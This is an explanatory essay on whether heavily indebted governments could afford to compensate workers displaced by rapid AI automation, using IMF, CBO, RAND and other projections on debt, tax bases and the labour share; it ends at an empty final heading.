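# Whether Heavily Indebted Governments Could Afford to Compensate Workers Who Lose Out to Rapid AI Automation

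## Government debt, tax revenue and dependence on wages

If artificial intelligence replaced a large share of human work within a few years, many people who lost their jobs would look to governments for income. It is unclear whether governments could afford to pay them, because most large governments already owe about a year's national output or more, and the rich ones raise much of their revenue by taxing wages.

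That depends on fiscal capacity: how much a government can raise in taxes and borrow on terms it can sustain.

### Debts and deficits

Economists judge a government's debt by its debt ratio, which is the debt as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Gross debt is everything the government owes, while net debt subtracts the financial assets it holds. For some countries the two differ widely. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected in its April 2026 *Fiscal Monitor* that Japan's gross debt would be 204% of GDP in 2026 and its net debt 134%. For Canada, the projections were 111% and 10%.

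A deficit is the amount by which a government's spending exceeds its revenue in a year. The figures below are the IMF's April projections, as percentages of GDP, and cover central, state and local government.

| Country | Gross debt, 2026 | Deficit, 2026 | Gross debt, 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 125.8 | 7.5 | 142.1 |
| Japan | 204.4 | 2.0 | 192.8 |
| Italy | 138.4 | 2.8 | 136.1 |
| France | 118.4 | 4.9 | 120.7 |
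| United Kingdom | 103.6 | 3.9 | 102.6 |
| China | 106.9 | 8.2 | 126.8 |
| India | 83.4 | 7.4 | 77.7 |
| Brazil | 96.5 | 7.7 | 106.5 |

The rows are not fully comparable, because the Chinese figures use a narrower definition of government than the IMF's own regular review of China, and the US debt figures leave out unfunded pension promises to government employees.

The IMF's October forecasts have since changed some of the numbers, mostly by small amounts. The forecast for Italy's gross debt in 2026 fell to 137.9% of GDP, according to Radiocor's news agency report *Fmi*. Deficit forecasts rose. Moraes's *FMI alerta* (2026) puts the combined 2026 deficit of the advanced economies at 5.2% of GDP, up from 4.8% in the April forecast, and EconoTimes' *IMF Data Show U.S. and France Face Fiscal Strain* (2026) puts France's deficit at 5.4%.

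A high debt ratio and a large deficit often do not go together. Japan has the highest ratio in the table and the smallest deficit, and the IMF expects its ratio to fall by about 14 points between 2025 and 2031, helped by strong nominal growth. The United States owes far less relative to its GDP but borrows so much each year that its ratio keeps climbing. A government that collects little tax can be in trouble at a lower debt ratio than Italy's. Low-income countries as a group owe only about 47% of GDP gross, yet interest takes more than 15% of their tax revenue, according to the IMF's *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes* (Dabla-Norris and Valdes, 2026).

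### How a debt ratio moves

Interest on past borrowing is a cost that a government cannot cut at will, so economists separate it from the rest of the budget. The primary balance is revenue minus spending, leaving out interest on debt. The interest-growth gap is the average interest rate on government debt minus the growth rate of GDP, both in nominal terms, that is, before any correction for inflation. With these two quantities one can work out next year's debt ratio from this year's:

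new ratio = old ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate) − primary balance

Interest raises the ratio of government debt to GDP by adding to existing debt, while economic growth lowers it by increasing GDP. A primary surplus lowers the ratio by paying off some of the debt, and a primary deficit raises it.

If a government owes 100% of GDP, has a primary balance of zero and its economy grows by 4% a year, paying 3% interest lowers its debt ratio to 99.0% after one year (100 × 1.03/1.04), while paying 5% raises it to 101.0%. At 3% interest, the government could run a primary deficit of about 1% of GDP every year and keep its debt ratio at 100%, but at 5% it would need a primary surplus of about 1%. The effect grows with the debt. For a government that owes 200% of GDP, each percentage point of difference between the interest rate and the growth rate changes the primary balance needed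 to keep the ratio steady by about 2% of GDP a year.

Suppose that, without raising new revenue, the same government spends 2% of GDP a year on displaced workers, people who lose their jobs because the work is no longer needed. After ten years its debt ratio is about 110% if the gap is −1 and about 131% if the gap is +1. The ratio eventually levels off near 208% if the gap is −1, but never levels off if it is +1. A negative gap therefore allows a permanent programme on borrowed money only if lenders still accept the same interest rate after the debt has doubled, which is doubtful.

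The rate in the formula is the average over all outstanding bonds, so it lags behind market rates. A treasury that sold a ten-year bond at 1% in 2020 pays 1% on it until 2030, whatever the rate on new bonds. This delay has protected governments for a while, but the protection is now wearing off. According to the IMF, interest payments worldwide rose from 2% to nearly 3% of GDP in four years. Dabla-Norris and Valdes expect the average interest cost of government financing to rise from 2.3% in 2021 to 3.7% by 2031. They published this forecast after ten-year yields in the Group of Seven had risen by over a percentage point in seven months.

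In the IMF's April projections, the global gap between interest rates and growth was still slightly negative, but primary deficits were large enough to raise the debt ratio anyway. Dabla-Norris and Valdes put the global primary deficit at 3.3% of GDP in 2026 and the level that would stabilise the debt ratio at around 2.6%. The April *Fiscal Monitor* put the primary deficit at 2.2%. Six months of fiscal deterioration could hardly explain the whole difference, so the two figures probably use different definitions, and the distance from the stabilising level is the more useful number. Valdes, who directs the IMF's Fiscal Affairs Department, said in Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026) that higher interest requires "a bigger primary result, just to stabilize debt".

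Compensation would therefore come on top of an adjustment that many governments have not yet made. It would also compete with other claims on public money. In the same interview, Valdes listed defence, pensions and health care for ageing populations, and climate investment, along with subsidies and tax cuts to offset high oil prices, measures that have cost governments about 0.5% of GDP on average.

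AI affects both interest rates and growth, the two terms of the gap. Faster growth would narrow the gap or make it more negative, and optimists count on this. But Dabla-Norris and Valdes include higher expected growth from AI, and stronger demand for investment, among the forces already pushing up interest rates in advanced countries. Rates can rise in anticipation of growth, before it produces any tax revenue.

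### Where the revenue comes from

Governments mainly tax wages, profits, consumption and property. Wages are subject to personal income tax and payroll tax. Personal income tax also applies to dividends, rents and other income. Payroll tax, which Europeans usually call a social contribution, is a percentage of wages that employers and employees pay to fund pensions, health care and unemployment benefits.

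The US federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a RAND study, Price and Suresh (2026) find that individual income and payroll taxes brought in 84% of federal revenue in 2024, and they describe both as taxes on labour income. That somewhat overstates the dependence on wages, which make up only around two-thirds of the income Americans declare on their individual returns. Individual income taxes supply about half of federal revenue and payroll taxes about 35%, so a rough estimate is that taxes on wages supply about two-thirds of the total. Taxes on company profits supply about a tenth.

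American states and cities are less exposed to falling wages because they rely more on sales and property taxes. Across all levels of government, though, the United States taxes consumption lightly. It has no value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that every European Union country levies at a standard rate of at least 15%. Firms along the supply chain collect VAT on their sales and reclaim the VAT they paid on their purchases, so the final consumer bears the tax.

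Taxes on labour bring in about half of the European Union's tax revenue. Europe relies more than the United States on both social contributions and consumption taxes, which have opposite effects on its dependence on wages. Social contributions bring in about a third of all tax revenue in France and more than that in Germany, against roughly a quarter in the United States. This makes the European welfare state, including the unemployment benefits that displaced workers would claim first, unusually dependent on payrolls. Consumption taxes supply more than a quarter of revenue in the European Union, against about a sixth in the United States. VAT is the same whether the buyer's money came from a wage or a dividend, so it partly protects revenue if income moves from workers to owners. The protection is limited because most households pay for their shopping out of wages and the rich save more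 of what they receive.

Poorer countries get a smaller share of their tax revenue from wages. In China, VAT is the largest single tax and the personal income tax brings in under a tenth of tax revenue. Brazil and India also rely heavily on taxes on goods and services, and in India only a small minority of adults pay any income tax. An AI shock would reduce these countries' tax revenue mainly by lowering consumer spending, and the effect would come later than in the United States or Germany.

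Few governments are preparing their tax systems for a change of this kind. *Revenue measures*, a review by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, found that a large majority of governments were introducing measures to raise more revenue in 2025–26 but were adapting more slowly to long-term structural change.

### Why an hour of work usually bears more tax than a machine

When an American firm spends $100 on an extra hour or two of an employee's time, about $7 goes to the employer's half of the payroll tax, which leaves a wage of $93. An employee in the 22% income tax bracket then pays another $7 in payroll tax and about $20 in federal income tax, so the government collects around $35 of the $100. In Germany, France and Italy, taxes and contributions take nearly half of what an employer spends on a worker with average pay.

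If the firm instead spends the $100 on a machine or AI software that does the same work, it deducts the $100 from its taxable profit, just as it would have deducted the wage. The government loses the $35 it would have collected in tax on the wage. It can tax the profit that the machine earns, but how much this raises depends on whether that profit is a normal return or economic rent. The normal return is the profit just enough to make an investment worthwhile. Economic rent is any profit above that, for example from market power or a scarce asset such as a well-placed site.

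Since 2025, American law has let firms deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. With a 21% tax on profits, a firm that buys a $100 machine saves $21 in tax at once. If the firm needs a 5% return and the machine brings in exactly that, $105 a year later, the tax is $22.05, which is worth $21 today. This cancels the initial saving, so the firm pays no net tax on the normal return over the machine's life. If the machine brings in $125 instead, the tax is $26.25, worth $25 today, and the government gains a net $4 in today's money. That is 21% of the economic rent, the return above the required 5%, which is worth about $19 today.

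Many countries in effect tax machines by making firms spread their deductions over years, which leaves part of the cost unrecovered. Lawder (2026), in *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue*, reports an IMF estimate that an ordinary tax on company profits makes capital 15% to 20% more expensive for firms. A machine's price also includes the wages of the people who built it, who pay tax. Even so, the effective tax rate (the tax collected on a kind of income divided by that income) is usually lower on capital than on labour, though estimates differ by country and method. Price and Suresh calculate that American corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour.

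Economists have not simply recommended closing the gap because taxes on the normal return discourage investment. The IMF research that Lawder describes supports the opposite change, which is to let firms deduct investment costs immediately while keeping the tax on economic rents. This would raise GDP by an estimated 2.1% to 2.7% in the long run. A machine that earns only the normal return would then bear no profit tax, while a worker pays a third or more in tax. The revenue from AI profits would depend on how much of them is rent, and there will be little rent if competition pushes the price of AI down to its cost.

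### The labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. For much of the twentieth century economists treated it as roughly constant. In the American business sector outside farming, the official measure stayed mostly between 60% and 66% from the late 1940s to the early 2000s, but since about 2010 it has mostly been below 60%. Karabarbounis and Neiman, in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), found that workers' share of the income that companies generate fell by about five percentage points worldwide between 1975 and 2012. They attributed roughly half of the fall to cheaper investment goods, especially computers. Other economists think part of the decline comes from how statisticians treat housing, depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed.

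A tax system can absorb a five-point fall in the labour share over nearly four decades, but a faster fall would be harder to absorb. Suppose a country collects 30% of labour income and 15% of capital income, and its labour share drops from 60% to 50%. Revenue falls from 24% of national income to 22.5%. In the debt rule, this leaves the primary balance 1.5 points lower every year, before the government pays any compensation. National income would have to be about 7% larger for revenue to stay where it was. These rates are hypothetical, but revenue falls as a share of national income in the same way wherever labour is taxed more heavily than capital. Much of the disagreement about whether governments could pay is about whether growth would make up for the revenue lost as income shifts away from wages.

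### What compensation can mean

Compensation covers several policies with very different costs. The most familiar is cash for displaced workers, as in unemployment insurance, usually for a limited time and in proportion to the lost wage. Wage insurance covers part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a worse-paid job. If someone who earned $60,000 finds work at $40,000, a scheme that covers half the difference pays $10,000 a year. This costs much less than full support and rewards going back to work, but it pays nothing to those who find no work at all. Retraining, often with an allowance for living costs, also depends on there being jobs for people to move into afterwards.

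All of these require an official to decide who counts as a displaced worker, which can be hard. A clerk whose office closes is easy to classify, but a graduate whom nobody hires because firms now give junior work to AI has lost no job and would fall outside most definitions. Payments to everyone avoid this problem, but they also go to people who have lost nothing, so a given budget does less for each person who has. Price and Suresh advise the American government to plan for a universal income or transfer programme in case labour income falls sharply, and add that it would need a robust source of funding.

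## The case that growth from AI would pay for compensation

Optimists argue that rapid automation would also make a country much richer. If AI does people's work more cheaply, output rises, and every extra dollar of output is income to somebody. Governments tax most income when people earn it and some of it again when they spend it, so revenue rises without any change in the law. Growth also lowers the ratio of debt to GDP, which gives the government more room to borrow. The government could use the extra revenue and borrowing to compensate the people who lost their jobs.

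Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, making a simple version of the claim: "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this." The IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* accepts, for governments in general, that AI could improve both the interest-growth gap and the primary balance if it meets expectations, "as long as spending does not rise as fast as revenues". Most of the dispute is about whether spending would rise that fast.

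Higher growth would lower debt ratios most for the most indebted governments. If GDP were 10% higher than expected, gross debt as a share of GDP would be about 19 percentage points lower in Japan and about 9 points lower in Britain.

There is also a precedent in the internet boom of the 1990s, which raised annual US federal revenue by about 2.2% of GDP, according to research cited in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026). By 1998 the budget was in surplus, but Congress had also raised taxes twice and cut defence spending after the Cold War, and the gains were gone within a decade.

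### The forecast without a boom

American estimates usually start from the baseline of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the non-partisan agency that prepares forecasts for Congress. The baseline assumes that tax and spending laws stay as they are. In February, CBO (2026) projected that federal debt held by the public would rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036, and its long-term projections reach 175% in 2056. This measure excludes state and local debt and debt that one part of the federal government owes another, so it is lower than the IMF's gross figure.

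Rising interest costs push the total deficit from 5.8% of GDP in 2026 to 6.7% in 2036, even though the primary deficit, which excludes interest, shrinks from 2.6% to 2.1%. By 2056 the government spends 27.9% of GDP and collects 18.8%, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*.

The baseline is probably too favourable. CBO finished it before the Supreme Court ruled many of the new tariffs illegal, and must assume that temporary tax cuts will expire on schedule. Auerbach and Gale (2026), in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, calculate that debt would reach 211% of GDP in 2056 if Congress extended those cuts and maintained government services. Interest rates have also risen since February. CBO estimates that rates one percentage point above its baseline would raise the debt to 222%, according to *CBO Issues Scary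 As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026), a press release from the Senate Budget Committee's Democrats.

### Four versions of an AI boom

The most careful test of the optimistic view is *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). Elmendorf directed the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) from 2009 to 2015. The paper adds faster growth in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) to the CBO baseline and estimates the federal debt thirty years later if Congress changed nothing. The baseline already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, so the extra growth in the paper's scenarios is on top of that.

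| Scenario | Extra productivity growth, points a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years, against baseline | Debt after 30 years, against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 | None | Everyone, in proportion to existing income | +16% | −39 points |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 | None | The richest fifth, as wages and capital income | +16% | −49 points |
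| Unequal growth with job losses | 0.5 | 2% | The richest fifth, as wages and capital income | +16% | −49 points |
| Capital takes the gains | 1.0 | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | +35% | −49 points |

The productivity gain applies only to businesses outside farming, which make up about three-quarters of the economy, so a half-point gain there adds 0.38 points directly to GDP growth. Extra investment brings the total to nearly half a point a year.

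Debt would be about 136% of GDP in 2056 under shared growth and about 126% under the other three scenarios, still well above today's 101%.

Dynan and colleagues assume that the job losses do not reduce GDP. Where 2% of workers drop out, about 3 million people at any time, they assume that others make up for the lost labour by working longer hours or becoming more skilled. Where 6% drop out, they assume that extra capital makes up for it. They note that the debt would fall by less if nothing replaced the lost labour.

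### Why inequality raises revenue and a shift to capital lowers it

The debt falls further when the gains go only to the rich because federal taxes are progressive. Households in the richest fifth pay on average 25.9% of their income in federal tax, against 20.6% for all households, so the government collects about five cents more from each extra dollar. The rich pay no Social Security tax, which funds the public pension, on wages above a maximum ($184,500 in 2026), but the income tax more than makes up for this. Inequality also keeps more people poor enough to qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, so the estimate cuts the saving on Medicaid and children's health insurance by a third. The net result is the 10-point difference between 39 and 49.

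A shift from labour to capital has the opposite effect. To estimate the tax rate on AI profits, Dynan and colleagues suppose that half of the new capital income is a normal return on new investment, taxed at about 10%. The other half comes from existing assets and economic rents, and is taxed at about 28%, which combines the 21% corporate tax with a 9% effective tax rate on capital gains. They lower the 19% average to 15% to allow for evasion.

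At that rate the government collects 42% less from each extra dollar than it would at the richest fifth's average rate. If the same boom raised wages as well as capital income, the debt would fall by 94 percentage points instead of 49, to about 81% of GDP, below today's level. The shift of income to capital cancels nearly half the gain from a boom twice as strong.

This result depends on how AI profits divide between rents and normal returns. The 28% rate is higher than the 25.9% that the richest fifth pay on average, so if AI profits were mostly rents and owners evaded little, the government would lose almost nothing from the shift. Competition among AI firms would increase the loss by eroding rents.

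The paper also leaves out the tax revenue lost when capital replaces a worker and some existing wage income becomes capital income, which is taxed at a lower rate. According to the paper, this loss should be small if the displaced workers were mostly low-paid. If AI displaced lawyers and programmers, the government would lose much more.

### How much compensation growth could buy

The optimistic case looks strongest when the extra revenue is compared with the number of people who need help. In the scenario where the gains go to capital, GDP is 9% higher after ten years. In an economy of about $32 trillion, that is an extra $2.9 trillion a year, which would raise about $430 billion if taxed at 15%. If a third of the eventual job losses had happened by then, about 3.4 million people would be out of work because of AI. The extra revenue would come to more than $125,000 per person, so paying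 each of them $30,000 a year would take less than a quarter of it.

Growth might not cover compensation if workers were displaced faster. If AI displaced 30% of the labour force in the same ten years, about 51 million people, and GDP was still only 9% higher, the extra revenue would be about $8,400 per displaced worker. To pay each of them $30,000, the government would need GDP to be about a third higher, and higher still to replace the taxes those workers used to pay. Dynan and colleagues assume that job losses build up gradually, and say that faster losses would be more disruptive. An optimist can reply that AI able to do the work of 51 million people would raise output by far more than 9%, and the calculations by Dynan and colleagues don't rule this out.

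### How far the labour share would have to fall

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives another argument that the tax base would hold up, calculating how far labour's share of income would have to drop before federal revenue fell at all. ITIF has an interest in a reassuring answer because its donors include technology companies and it opposes raising taxes on capital to prepare for automation.

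ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, from May 2026, calculates how far the labour share would have to fall for revenue to drop. It starts with a labour share of 57% and revenue of $4.7 trillion. With ordinary growth and a steady labour share, revenue rises to about $4.9 trillion a year later. The labour share would have to fall to about 52% within that year to bring revenue back below $4.7 trillion, and to about 21% to keep it below that level for ten years. ITIF considers a fall to 21% close to implausible, since the share mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023.

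Much of this depends on the growth rate. ITIF uses the 2004–2024 average of about 4.5% a year, which includes inflation. In its method, total revenue is about 17% of GDP and the tax on wages is about 17% of wages, so a year's growth offsets a fall in the labour share of nearly the same size. Growth of 4.5% offsets a fall of 4.3 percentage points. After inflation, growth averaged only about 2% a year, so a fall of about two points in one year would be enough to reduce what the revenue can buy.

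Keeping revenue from falling in dollars is also a low bar for a government with rising costs. If the labour share dropped by one percentage point a year for ten years, revenue in ITIF's method would grow every year and still end up about 1.7% of GDP lower than with a steady share. Some of ITIF's other assumptions work against its own case, since it adds no extra growth from AI and treats income that moves from workers to owners as untaxed. In their RAND study, Price and Suresh start from different assumptions about growth and wages and reach the opposite result.

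ITIF expects displaced workers to move into new occupations, as in earlier waves of technology, but its argument requires only that somebody finds work, not necessarily the same people. Dynan and colleagues cite research on the American towns most exposed to Chinese imports in the 2000s. Employment there recovered, but almost entirely because new people entered the workforce, and few of those who had lost jobs found new ones. If AI had a similar effect, the tax base would recover while many displaced workers still needed help. Growth could pay for compensation most easily in that case.

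### How much growth would be enough

Compensation is easier to afford if growth also stops the debt ratio from rising. Estimates of the growth needed vary, but all are higher than Bessent's 3%. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026) estimates 3.3% a year after inflation, or more if the gains go mostly to capital. CBO projects 1.8%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that 3.5% to 4% is needed. CBO director Phillip Swagel gave a rough figure of 5% to 6%, according to Ma.

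Swagel's figure follows from the debt rule. With debt at 100% of GDP, a primary deficit of 2.6% and an interest rate of 4.5%, nominal GDP must grow about 7.3% a year to keep the debt-to-GDP ratio steady, or a little over 5% after 2% inflation. The other estimates are lower, probably because the average rate on existing debt is still closer to 3% and because growth shrinks the primary deficit.

Dynan and colleagues' scenarios add between 0.5 and 1 percentage point a year to GDP growth, which would raise CBO's 1.8% projection to between 2.3% and 2.8%. The American economy has grown by 3% or more in only four of the last twenty years, and never two years in a row.

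### Whether spending would lag behind GDP

Shared growth lowers the debt ratio by 39 points, 30 of which come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Optimists usually stress tax revenue, but higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 points. The other 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. If the boom did not raise interest rates at all, the ratio would be another 12 points lower.

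Some of this lag is in the law. Social Security ties a new retiree's pension to wages but afterwards raises it only with prices, so pensioners fall behind workers when productivity speeds up. Higher incomes also lift some people above the limit for Medicaid. Other parts come from CBO's forecasting conventions. In its alternative scenarios, CBO assumes that faster growth does not affect spending on Medicare, the health insurance for older people, during the first ten years. Dynan and colleagues make a similar assumption about discretionary spending, which Congress sets every year for defence, schools, research and transport. In their projection, it rises only with inflation for ten years and keeps pace with GDP later, so it falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

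American governments have not behaved like this in the past. Non-defence discretionary spending and benefits outside Social Security and the large health programmes have shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, and defence spending has shown none for three. Revenue has stayed level too, because Congress has tended to cut taxes when they rose relative to incomes. Dynan and colleagues therefore say the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". If all spending kept pace with GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points of improvement would remain, and debt would reach about 166% of GDP in 2056. This is the most pessimistic case, since it would require Congress to make Social Security more generous than it is under current law.

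Other governments may benefit even less from this lag. Britain raises its state pension every year by wage growth, inflation or 2.5%, whichever is highest, and German pensions broadly follow wages. When productivity raises wages in these countries, pension spending rises too.

The lag is the main source of money for compensation. Thirty points of GDP over thirty years is roughly 1% of GDP a year. Congress could spend that on displaced workers and keep the debt close to its baseline path, but it would have to let spending on pensions, schools and defence shrink relative to the economy for decades while incomes rose.

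Neither ITIF's figures nor the four scenarios include any new payments to people who lose their jobs. Dynan and colleagues also leave out the extra claims that unemployed people would make on existing benefits. Two other teams include some of these costs. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, find that an exceptional productivity boom could cut the annual deficit from about 6% to 2% of GDP by 2036, but that five effects, including more people claiming income support, could together reverse over half of that gain. Gaudette and Moller (2026), in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, report the Budget Lab at Yale's estimate that AI would lower deficits by 1.6% of GDP, but only by 0.8% after counting job disruption and spending on displaced workers. In the Yale estimate, growth pays for the help, but most of the existing deficit remains.

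## The case that automation removes revenue when it is most needed

Pessimists expect the same tax system to fail just when displaced workers need it. Most of the revenue comes from taxes on wages, highly paid office workers pay a disproportionate share, and AI is reaching office work first. If those workers lose their jobs, the government loses the tax on their wages in the same months they apply for support. Price and Suresh develop this argument for the US federal government.

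### The workers who pay the most tax

Price and Suresh's 84% is at the high end of estimates of the share of federal revenue that depends on wages. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a RAND brief by Wenger, Price and Monique Martineau (2026), puts the share at about two-thirds, and a Brookings commentary puts it at about three-quarters. In Britain, income tax and national insurance, the country's payroll tax, made up 42% of all tax revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. If unemployment there rose from 5% to 20% and the newly unemployed had earned average pay, the government would lose about 7% of its tax revenue.

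The loss would be larger if the unemployed had earned more than the average. Wenger's brief estimates that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work, and that lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals would be hit hardest. Under the 2026 rules, an unmarried lawyer who earns $250,000 and the lawyer's employer together owe about $82,000 in federal income and payroll tax. Five unmarried clerks who earn $50,000 each have the same total wages, but they and their employer owe about $57,000.

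The best-paid tenth of American workers earn nearly 40% of all wages. Even if all wages were taxed at the same rate, these workers would supply about a quarter of federal revenue, and their actual share is higher because their rates are higher. But replacing one lawyer puts fewer people out of work than replacing five clerks who together earn the same amount. For each dollar of lost wages, automating highly paid office work therefore costs the government more in lost tax but less in claims for help.

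At the pace RAND expects, the loss would be manageable. If 15% of work hours disappeared over 15 years, those hours paid average wages and nobody found other work, federal revenue would end up about 10% lower. That is less than 1% a year, while GDP normally grows by about 4% a year before adjusting for inflation. The pessimistic argument therefore holds only if displacement is much faster or losses are concentrated among top earners.

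### Two questions about displacement

Price and Suresh consider four scenarios, which differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether suppliers sell AI at a monopoly price or at cost. They also consider two scales of displacement, a hypothetical one in which AI takes over all human labour and a transitional one in which it displaces 10% of the workforce, about 17 million people. In their simulations, extra corporate profits do not make up for the lost taxes on wages unless Congress raises corporate tax rates steeply, and cheap AI can reduce revenue further.

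A made-up economy shows how these results arise. Its GDP is $1,000 billion, made up of $600 billion in wages and $400 billion in capital income. The government collects 30% of wages and 15% of capital income, and it owes $1,000 billion. AI can do any job for a sixth of the wage, and that sixth counts as capital income because it goes to the owners of chips and power plants. AI produces exactly what the displaced workers used to produce, and they find no new work. The figures below are illustrations in billions of dollars, not RAND's results.

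| Case | GDP | Wages | Capital income | Tax revenue | Change in revenue | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 240 | | 100% |
| 10% displaced, monopoly price | 1,000 | 540 | 460 | 231 | −4% | 100% |
| 10% displaced, AI at cost | 950 | 540 | 410 | 224 | −7% | 105% |
| All displaced, monopoly price | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 150 | −38% | 100% |
| All displaced, AI at cost | 500 | 0 | 500 | 75 | −69% | 200% |

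If automation displaced every worker, a tax on wages would raise nothing. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show formally that the most a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches one. This is because, beyond some tax rate, people work so much less that revenue falls. If that rate were 60%, labour taxes could raise at most 36% of output when labour's share of income was 60%, and at most 6% when it was 10%.

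If the displaced 10% found new jobs at their old pay, revenue would end up higher than before AI instead of lower, because their output would add to what AI produces. Under monopoly pricing, GDP would rise to $1,060 billion and revenue to $249 billion. With AI sold at cost, revenue would be about $242 billion, slightly above its level before AI.

Price and Suresh warn that rapid automation would shock the budget as much as a recession. People rarely move straight from one job to the next, and while they search they pay little tax and spend less. In the recession of 2008–09, federal revenue fell by about 18% in two years, partly because Congress cut taxes. After such a shock passes, the government still owes the debt it took on to get through it.

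### When wages become profits

Under monopoly pricing, an AI supplier can charge nearly as much as the worker used to cost, because the employer has no cheaper alternative. Most of the old wage then becomes the supplier's profit. The lawyer on $250,000 costs an employer about $265,000 including the employer's payroll tax, and the federal government collects $82,000 of that, or 31%. If the whole $265,000 became profit, the 21% corporate tax would raise about $56,000, which is $26,000 less than the government collects now.

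Automating the clerks' jobs would cause almost no shortfall in revenue, because federal taxes take about 21% of what a clerk on $50,000 costs an employer, the same as the corporate rate. The revenue lost under monopoly pricing therefore comes almost entirely from well-paid jobs.

Price and Suresh estimate that corporate rates would have to roughly double. That fits the top of the pay scale, where a 37% income tax and a 3.8% Medicare tax add up to 40.8%, nearly twice the 21% corporate rate. To match the tax on the lawyer's whole salary, the corporate rate would have to rise by only about half.

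Shareholders also pay tax on the profits they receive from companies. The top rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8%, so a wealthy American who received AI profits immediately and paid the full rates would pay about 40% in combined corporate and personal tax, about the same as on a top salary. In practice the government collects far less, because owners can delay selling their shares for years and because, as Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) points out, retirement accounts and charitable endowments hold much of the country's capital. At Dynan and colleagues' estimate of 28% for economic rents, before evasion, the gap for the lawyer would be only about three cents per dollar. The loss would be far greater for a country whose AI suppliers were foreign.

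Timing makes the gap worse, because tax withheld from wages stops as soon as a job ends, while tax on AI profits can arrive years later. American firms deduct the full cost of most equipment when they buy it and can carry losses forward, so a supplier that is still building data centres may owe little corporate tax while its customers are already dismissing staff.

### When prices fall

If many firms can offer equally capable AI, competition pushes its price down to the cost of running it. The savings on wages then go to buyers through lower prices instead of to firms as profit. In the made-up economy, AI does $60 billion worth of work for $10 billion, so buyers save $50 billion. People can buy as much as before in total, but GDP in money terms falls to $950 billion. Because the government taxes money income, its revenue falls by 7%, compared with 4% under monopoly pricing.

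The government still owes $1,000 billion, which is now 105% of GDP, and each of those dollars buys about 5% more, so lenders gain at taxpayers' expense. Some spending is also hard to reduce. For example, Social Security pensions rise with consumer prices, but the law does not lower them when prices fall.

Slower inflation would make debt harder to stabilize even if prices never fell. If cheap AI left prices 5% lower after five years than they would otherwise have been, nominal growth would be about one percentage point a year lower, and inflation would probably stay low but positive. By the debt rule, a government that owed 100% of GDP would then need a primary balance about 1% of GDP higher in each of those years to keep its debt ratio steady. Lower inflation would eventually reduce the interest rate on its debt too, but only as old bonds came due.

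Japan gives an idea of how long this can last. Its nominal GDP was lower in 2012 than in 1997, and over those 15 years its gross debt rose from about 100% of GDP to more than 220%. Large deficits caused most of the rise, and nominal GDP did not grow to offset them.

A central bank can reduce the threat from falling prices by responding to them. Price and Suresh recommend using monetary or fiscal tools to keep total spending from shrinking, but cautiously, to avoid adding to the debt. If the central bank kept GDP at $1,000 billion, other prices and wages would be about 5% higher, revenue would be about $235 billion, and the debt ratio would stay at 100%. The government would collect more than under monopoly pricing, because part of the gain from cheap AI would go to workers who still had jobs and paid the higher rate on their wages. AI sold at cost is worse for the budget than a monopoly mainly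 if the central bank fails, as Japan's did for many years.

### More claims at the same moment

Governments often fund unemployment support with taxes on employment, so job losses reduce revenue just as more people claim support. American states finance unemployment benefits mainly through a payroll tax on employers, and nearly all states must balance their budgets, so they tend to cut other services when revenue drops. Social contributions create the same problem on a larger scale in France and Germany.

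Workers who lose wages also spend less in shops and on services. This lowers the revenue of businesses that have nothing to do with AI and, as Price and Suresh point out, the taxes that federal and state governments collect from them.

*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates six scenarios for an average OECD member country over ten years. Total tax revenue is roughly flat in the most favourable scenario and falls by up to 15% in the least favourable. Once support for displaced workers is subtracted, the worst decline is 28%, even though the researchers assume relatively modest spending. The researchers, who work with the Windfall Trust, an organisation concerned with how to share AI's gains, stress that these figures are not predictions.

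The size of support payments seems to matter less for government debt when growth is strong. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports Yale Budget Lab scenarios in which AI speeds up growth but pushes some people out of the workforce. If each of them received $5,500 a year, about what unemployment benefits pay now, federal debt would reach around 108% of GDP in 2035. If each received $42,000, the average value of retirement benefits, it would reach 112%.

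### Whether growth defeats the argument

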